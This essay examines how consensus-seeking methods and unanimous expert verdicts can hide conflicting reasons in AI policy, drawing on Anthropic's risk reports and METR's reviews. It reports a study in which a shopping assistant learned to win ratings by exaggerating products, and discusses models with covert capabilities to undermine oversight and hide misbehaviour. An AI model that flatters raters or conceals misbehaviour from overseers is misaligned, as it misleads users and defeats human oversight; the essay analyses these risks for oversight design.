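Suppose the Habermas Machine drafts three statements for the campaigner and the firm, all supporting licences. The first says AI will probably become dangerous, the second says AI will probably stay safe and the industry needs stability, and the third gives no reason. Each party rejects one of the first two drafts, but both can sign the third, so a search for the most widely endorsed statement will favour leaving out the reasons. This is an inference from the design, and it would take an experiment to find out how often real groups end up with such statements.

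The opinions and criticisms could prevent this. If the two parties write down their forecasts, the model has enough information to draft a fourth statement, which says that they both want licences but disagree about whether AI will be dangerous. This would be a good result by the standards of *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), which argues that mediation can clarify what people disagree about before they vote or negotiate, and that the AI's statements should be proposals which people can still criticise or reject. But the fourth statement may be less popular than the third, because each party would learn from it that its ally's reasons contradict its own.

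*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus.

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts or comments approved by people who usually disagree. It works well for factual claims such as "this AI model can break into a hospital's network", because people with opposite biases are unlikely to make the same mistake. For policies, it may reward spurious unanimity, which arises when people with opposite forecasts and opposite values support the same policy. Two people who usually disagree are more likely than two like-minded people to differ in both ways, and the method would give extra weight to their agreement on licences.

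*Habermolt* (2026) explains that Pol.is, an online tool for large discussions, groups people by their votes and shows where they disagree instead of producing one consensus statement. If participants voted on "AI will become dangerous within a decade" as well as on licences, they would split on the forecast but agree on licences, and an organiser who saw both results would know to ask why. The disagreement would show up only if somebody thought to put the forecast to a vote.

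### Asking for the missing information

A developer could ask raters for conditional preferences, such as "Would you still choose this answer if you knew that AI was dangerous?" For incident reporting, the campaigner and the firm would both say yes whether or not AI was dangerous. For licences, the campaigner would say yes only if AI was dangerous and the firm only if it was not, so the label would no longer be unanimous.

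The two would give the same answer about pre-release approval, which a shared forecast can justify. The developer can't tell these two cases apart from yes-or-no answers, because they leave out how much each party gains or loses. Like the minister, the developer would have to ask each rater how likely D would need to be for them to change sides.

Asking each rater for one such number is much easier than asking for a full list of probabilities and utilities, but it works only when one uncertain fact matters. Ten yes-or-no uncertainties produce 1,024 possible states, far too many to ask about. Raters can also misreport their numbers to make a policy they want look justified.

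In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let raters judge an answer after seeing its consequences. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant, using a larger language model in place of human raters. One version learned from ratings given right after a conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome. They then tested both versions with 200 people.

| Training | Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | Rating after learning whether the purchase met the user's needs | Regret rate |
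|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first version had learned to please customers by exaggerating what the products could do. Rating with hindsight removed much of the reward for exaggerating, which is a strong argument for collecting ratings after the outcome is known, in cases where it is easy to establish.

Nobody can quickly check whether AI will become dangerous within a decade. Liang and colleagues' method simulates outcomes using the AI's own model of the world, so the AI's forecast replaces the raters'. If that forecast gave D a probability of 0.4, the campaigner would no longer want licences, and the agreement would disappear. But the factual dispute would then be decided on the AI's forecast alone, which might be worse than either person's.

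Developers could instead try to improve the raters' forecasts. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the system really behaves before they compare its answers. They warn that this becomes manipulation if the examples are unrepresentative, for instance because a company left out the failures. The firm in our example makes AI, so the campaigner would have good reason to distrust a briefing it had written.

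In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), Kazeev and Phan accept that asking people what they would prefer if a belief proved false is better than ordinary feedback. They consider it only a partial remedy, because people's existing beliefs can distort their answers and accuracy still depends on what people prefer instead of what is true. They also note that people often confuse moral claims with factual ones. They want developers to hold AI to a minimum standard of factual accuracy, measured by calibration and forecasting tests instead of raters' approval. Under such a standard, an assistant couldn't tell the campaigner that D is likely and the firm that it isn't. The standard gives less guidance on the right probability for D, since forecasts of D can't be scored until the decade is over.

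The question raters are asked can itself mix facts with values. The answer to "Will AI become dangerous?" depends on what will happen and on which harms count as dangerous. A rater who worries about unemployment and one who worries only about extinction could expect the same events and report very different probabilities. A more precise question, such as whether AI will cause a given number of deaths, separates facts from values better but may leave out harms that some raters care about.

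People's answers may also be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two existing data sets and found that, for 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. People who answer simple comparisons inconsistently may also give inconsistent answers about the probability at which they would change sides.

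Inferring probabilities and utilities from people's choices would avoid these questions, but the results might not describe anyone's reasons. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* points out that the probabilities and utilities that represent a person's preferences must also be the person's actual reasons for those preferences. If a firm's owners plan to sell at the first sign of trouble, a program could wrongly infer that they think D is unlikely, and so wrongly call the firm's agreement with the campaigner spurious.

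## What should an oversight body do with a unanimous recommendation?

An oversight body should find out why its members agree before it acts on their agreement, because some of their reasons may stop holding sooner than others. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. METR reviewed the assessment in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) based this judgment mainly on the models' still-limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

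### One verdict, different grounds

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. Anthropic also argues that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that its models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that it has missed. Here it relies on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to misbehave, and its alignment tests. It expects its safeguards to prevent catastrophe in most of the remaining cases.

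METR and Anthropic therefore share one reason for their conclusion, limited capabilities, but METR gives Anthropic's other reasons much less weight. Their agreement isn't spurious unanimity, because it concerns a fact and doesn't depend on opposed values. They could still come to disagree as capabilities grow. Suppose a hypothetical reviewer and company both estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities.

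| | Model is dangerously misaligned | Such a model could cause a catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, now | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Company, now | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reviewer, stronger model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 20 |
| Company, stronger model | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in 2,000 |

They agree exactly about the present model, but their estimates for the stronger one differ by a factor of 100.

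The company's estimate might not stay so low, either. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. If a model can hide misbehaviour, a clean record is much weaker evidence that it behaves well. A rise in capabilities could therefore lead the reviewer and the company to disagree, or it could alarm them both.

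Anthropic's assessment covers its models as of 15 July. In September, METR examined a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked (METR, 2026). Anthropic lists a sudden change in capabilities with scale among the limitations of its argument.

The order of Anthropic's argument has also changed, which its risk ratings alone would not show. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) began its case with prior expectations and the alignment tests. METR (2026) reviewed a related Anthropic report in March and disagreed mainly about how sensitive those tests were. By August, the claim about covert capabilities came first. Anthropic's rating also went from "very low" to "low", which the company attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new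 alignment concerns* (2026).

A shared verdict can also hide a disagreement about what to do next. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July. But METR thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. Anthropic thought they hadn't, though with less confidence than before. Anthropic has said which protections it plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold, including ambitious research on security. A panel that recorded only that the risk was low would have left out the disagreement about whether the models had reached the threshold, and therefore whether those protections were already due.

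### Voting on conclusions or on premises

Suppose three experts advise the minister on whether a new model is too dangerous to release. They agree that the model is too dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, might try to, and would get past the safeguards.

| Member | Could it cause a catastrophe? | Might it try? | Would the safeguards fail? | Too dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tester | No | Yes | Yes | No |
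| Alignment researcher | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Security engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three members clear the model. Yet a majority answers yes to each of the three questions, and three yeses mean that the model is too dangerous. Nehring's judges were in the same position when they decided whether a defendant owed damages. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that if a voting procedure accepts every consistent combination of opinions, treats all members alike and decides every question by the same rule, some combinations will leave the group with an incomplete or inconsistent set of opinions.

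The panel can vote on the conclusion and clear the model, but then it has no set of reasons that a majority accepts. If it instead votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, it has consistent reasons for a verdict that every member rejects.

Voting on premises catches more dangers than voting on the conclusion, but raises more false alarms. Suppose each member answers each question correctly 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the true answer to all three questions is yes, a vote on premises detects the danger 48 percent of the time, and a vote on the conclusion 27 percent. If exactly one of the true answers is no, a vote on premises wrongly judges the model dangerous 13 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a vote on the conclusion.

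The members' reasons can even point to the opposite conclusion from their unanimous verdict. On the same assumptions, all three clear a dangerous model 28 percent of the time, and a model that is safe because it lacks exactly one of the three dangers 62 percent of the time. A minister who hears only the unanimous verdict should therefore become somewhat more confident that the model is safe. If she sees the whole table, she should become less confident, because two of the three members said yes to each question, and the model is safe only if at least one of those majorities is wrong. The answers in the table are 7/3 times as likely if all three dangers are real as they are if exactly one is missing.

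This calculation treats every member as equally reliable on every question. If the capability tester knows far more about capabilities than the others, her "no" may deserve more weight than their two yeses, and the model may be safe after all. The minister still needs to know how each member answered each question.

Yes-or-no votes on premises can also mislead. If every member gives each of three independent dangers a probability of 0.6, the panel will vote yes on each, although every member thinks the probability of all three together is 0.6³, or about 0.22. An oversight body should therefore ask members for their probabilities.

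### A belief that a regulator can inspect

Gilboa and colleagues imagine how a financial regulator might apply No-Betting-Pareto. Companies that proposed a merger or a large swap of assets would have to justify it, either beforehand or in a later audit. They would set out the possible states of the world, what each party has now, what the deal would change, and a single belief under which no party loses. The regulator would specify in advance which utility functions they could use, with the most risk aversion for a pension fund, less for an investment bank, and the least for a hedge fund.

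Gilboa and colleagues think the case for such a rule is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, because employees could lose their life savings in a bet between two funds. They compare the exercise to the analyses firms already present when seeking merger approval, but they don't offer it as a finished policy.

The wording "no party loses" is slightly too weak because it would approve Ann and Bill's bet. Neither of them minds risk, so if both gave expensive oil a probability of one half, neither would expect to lose. No-Betting-Pareto rules the bet out because it requires everyone to gain. A regulator who prescribed even slight aversion to risk would also rule it out, because both would then be worse off betting at that probability.

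Applied to AI policy, the procedure would require the campaigner and the firm to submit one probability that AI becomes dangerous (state D). For pre-release approval they could submit 0.45. For exclusive licences they would find no figure to submit, unless they manipulated the rest of their submission, and they would have several opportunities:

- The parties write the list of states. They could add the miracle cure that made licences pass in an earlier example, or leave out a question on which they secretly expect opposite answers. The regulator should draw up the list herself.
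- They could understate their losses. A regulator can prescribe a pension fund's aversion to risk, but she has no standard figure for how much a campaigner should dislike concentrated power. She can at least compare the firm's claims with its accounts.
- They could leave other people out. Suppose a start-up would lose 2 from licences in both states because it couldn't get one. No belief could make it gain, so the scheme would fail as soon as the regulator counted the start-up as a party.

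The parties also don't have to believe the probability they submit, so passing the test doesn't show that the evidence supports the policy.

### A procedure for the minister

An oversight body can combine this test with a more careful way of collecting forecasts.

1. **Fix the question.** The body writes down the exact policy, the alternative to it, who is affected, and what would count as D by what date.
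2. **Collect probabilities and values separately and in private.** Each party gives a probability for D, and then its gain or loss in each state. It also says how likely D would have to be before it changed sides. The body can check these answers against one another. For approval, the firm's gain of 6 and loss of 4 imply that it would change sides at 0.6, so if it says 0.8, it has made a mistake or is hiding something.
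3. **Exchange reasons.** The parties see each other's evidence and put questions to each other, which can correct a mistake they share, as in the urn example.
4. **Estimate again, in private.** A party may have learned something, or it may have given in to a more confident speaker. Comparing the two rounds shows who moved, and each party can explain why.
5. **Test the policy across the whole range of forecasts,** including some outside the parties' own.
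6. **Publish the grounds** along with the recommendation.
7. **Set review triggers** at the forecasts where someone would change sides.

Suppose the campaigner and the firm exchange reasons, and the campaigner then lowers its probability of D from 0.7 to 0.55 while the firm raises its own from 0.05 to 0.2. By the campaigner's new estimate, both gain from approval, the campaigner 2.5 and the firm 0.5, so the campaigner no longer has to think the firm is making a mistake. The firm still has to think the campaigner is making one, because by the firm's estimate the campaigner would lose 1.

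For the three proposals, the body could report the following.

| Proposal | Forecasts at which both parties gain | What the body can report | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | All | Both gain however likely D is | If the text changes or an unlisted loss appears |
| Pre-release approval | Between 0.3 and 0.6 | Both gain if D is moderately likely | If the body's forecast reaches 0.3 or 0.6 |
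| Exclusive licences | None | The parties agree only because their forecasts conflict | No trigger helps, because the scheme needs a separate justification |

The triggers apply to the body's own forecast, so it has to decide how to combine its sources before it sees their figures. Otherwise, it could choose the verdict by choosing the method. With the parties' original figures, plain averaging gives 0.375, which is between the triggers, but geometric pooling gives 0.26, which is below the lower one. With the revised figures, the two methods give 0.375 and about 0.36.

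Starting from a forecast of 0.375, the body would reach the lower trigger if it saw evidence 1.4 times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. It would reach the upper trigger if it saw evidence 2.5 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. Reaching a trigger should start a review, not repeal the law. With equal weights, approval still adds 3 to the parties' combined utility in either state, but outside the triggers the body can no longer say that the policy benefits both parties.

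Nobody can measure the probability of D directly, so the body also needs triggers that people can observe. For the verdict that METR and Anthropic share, the obvious trigger is good evidence of strong covert capabilities, which would undermine METR's main reason and much of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a trigger of this sort, and the dispute over whether its models had crossed it shows how hard such triggers can be to apply. Mowshowitz expects that if a company's model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Someone outside the company should therefore decide whether a trigger has been reached.

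Outsiders may find that difficult too. The November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) suggests that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A fixed review date is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change.

Companies may object to publishing the grounds for a verdict. Because of Anthropic's redactions, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusion, but they know how much of it they are taking on trust. Withheld evidence also mattered in the review of misalignment risk, where examples that Anthropic had kept from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

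### Does structured questioning work?

In *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), Hemming and colleagues tested parts of this procedure by asking 76 people, in eight groups, to forecast 14 events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, then checking the forecasts against the outcomes. Participants investigated each question, gave a private estimate, discussed their differences, and privately estimated again before the researchers combined their answers. A group's combined estimate was almost always more accurate than those of its individual members, and the discussion and second round improved the estimates further, partly by exposing ambiguous wording.

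The mathematician Roger Cooke developed another approach, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke (2017) compared it with equal weighting in 33 professional studies. To avoid favoring performance weighting, they set the weights using some of the test questions and scored the results on the others. Performance weighting scored better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined accuracy with precision. Its ranges were much narrower but less statistically reliable than those from equal weighting.

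These results support separate estimates, discussion and a second round, but they don't show that anyone can forecast D well. Experts on a reef or a volcano can be tested on questions similar to the one that matters, whereas someone who forecasts next year's AI benchmarks well may know little about catastrophe. Discussion may also change very little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the worried group and the sceptics were still far apart after eight weeks of it. Convergence wouldn't prove much, because people can move towards a wrong answer together.

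But less structured methods have obvious weaknesses. In February, Anthropic based its finding about its model's research abilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys, meaning answers where things given an 80 percent probability happen about 80 percent of the time. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its finding.

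### How existing bodies handle disagreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has the most developed rules. Authors following its 2010 guidance on uncertainty rate the evidence for a finding separately from the agreement about it, so a finding can have high agreement and limited evidence. The verdict that METR and Anthropic share looks like such a finding. When IPCC authors can justify a probability, they express it in words with fixed meanings, such as "very unlikely" for 10 percent or less. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. He would be inclined to call the same risk medium, but without definitions it's hard to tell how far he disagrees with the company.

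The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become too confident in it. It suggests that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them, as in the second step of the minister's procedure. When governments can't reach consensus on a report, the IPCC's rules require it to explain their differing views and, on request, record them.

Even so, pursuing agreement can hide important information. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The figures left out future rapid changes in ice sheet flow because the IPCC thought too little was known to estimate them. In *The Limits of Consensus*, published the same year, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the IPCC should describe more fully the possibilities that scientists did not agree on.

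The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, follows the IPCC in summarising evidence without recommending policies. Its contributors acknowledge that they disagree. In the January 2025 edition they wrote that some experts thought a loss of human control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe. A minister can test a policy against these three positions, though she won't know how many experts hold each one or what probabilities they have in mind.

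The UN General Assembly took a similar approach when it created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. It asked the panel for an annual summary that is policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive". This rules out misleadingly unanimous recommendations, but the panel's members can still agree on a statement that they understand differently, such as one that AI risks are "serious".

The European Union's scientific panel has a more direct role. Under the AI Act, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The alert must describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. This is close to publishing the grounds of a decision, except that the grounds go to the AI Office. But if the members all want an alert for different reasons, and no one reason has a majority, writing a single statement of reasons could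 lead the panel into the discursive dilemma. The panel could then list each reason separately, with the number of members who accept it.

### When asking for reasons does harm

Asking for reasons can break up a useful coalition. Sunstein values incompletely theorized agreements partly because they let people act together without first settling an argument about principles. The campaigner might accept approval of the policy until it learns that the firm wants it because the firm expects the danger never to come. The campaigner might then withdraw in disgust, even though its own expected gain hasn't changed.

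As a rough calculation, suppose an oversight body gives the parties equal weight and sees proposals like the licensing scheme as often as proposals like the approval scheme. If it passes both kinds without asking for the parties' reasons, their combined utility changes by −1 for each licensing scheme and +3 for each approval scheme. Exposing the reasons stops the licensing schemes, which avoids a loss of 1 each time. If it also breaks up the coalition behind an approval scheme with probability q, the expected loss is 3q. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if q is below 1/3.

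The procedure also takes time. METR published its review of Anthropic's July assessment on 20 October, four weeks after recording its observations of the newer Mythos 5.2. A body that insisted on several rounds for every bill could end up advising on models that companies had already replaced. The body can keep the full procedure for policies that would be hard to undo, such as licences that create a protected industry. The minister can skip most of the steps for incident reporting, which each party would still want if the other's forecast were right.

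Strategic answers are harder to deal with. The alignment researcher on the three-member panel thinks the model is safe, but the panel would reject it if everyone voted honestly on the premises. If she falsely answers no to all three questions, two of the majorities disappear and the panel clears the model. Parties to a bill can also misstate their forecasts, and the campaigner and the firm could do so to get approval under the stricter test.

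Forecasters partly solve this by scoring people on the squared difference between their stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 and says so can expect a score of 0.21. If they say 0.55 instead, they can expect 0.2325, so lying worsens their expected score. But nobody can score a forecast of D for years, and the firm may care far more about the bill than about its record. The body could score both parties on questions that will be settled within months and publish the results, which would give each a reputation to lose.

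Privacy encourages candour, but it conflicts with publishing the grounds. A firm that tells investors its products are safe won't report a private probability of 0.3 if newspapers will print it. Researchers using Cooke's method commonly publish the experts' names and estimates without linking the two. That doesn't work with two parties, because everyone would guess who said 0.7. The body could instead keep each party's forecast confidential and publish the range of forecasts at which both gain, which is 0.3 to 0.6 for approval. For licences, it would report that no such range exists.
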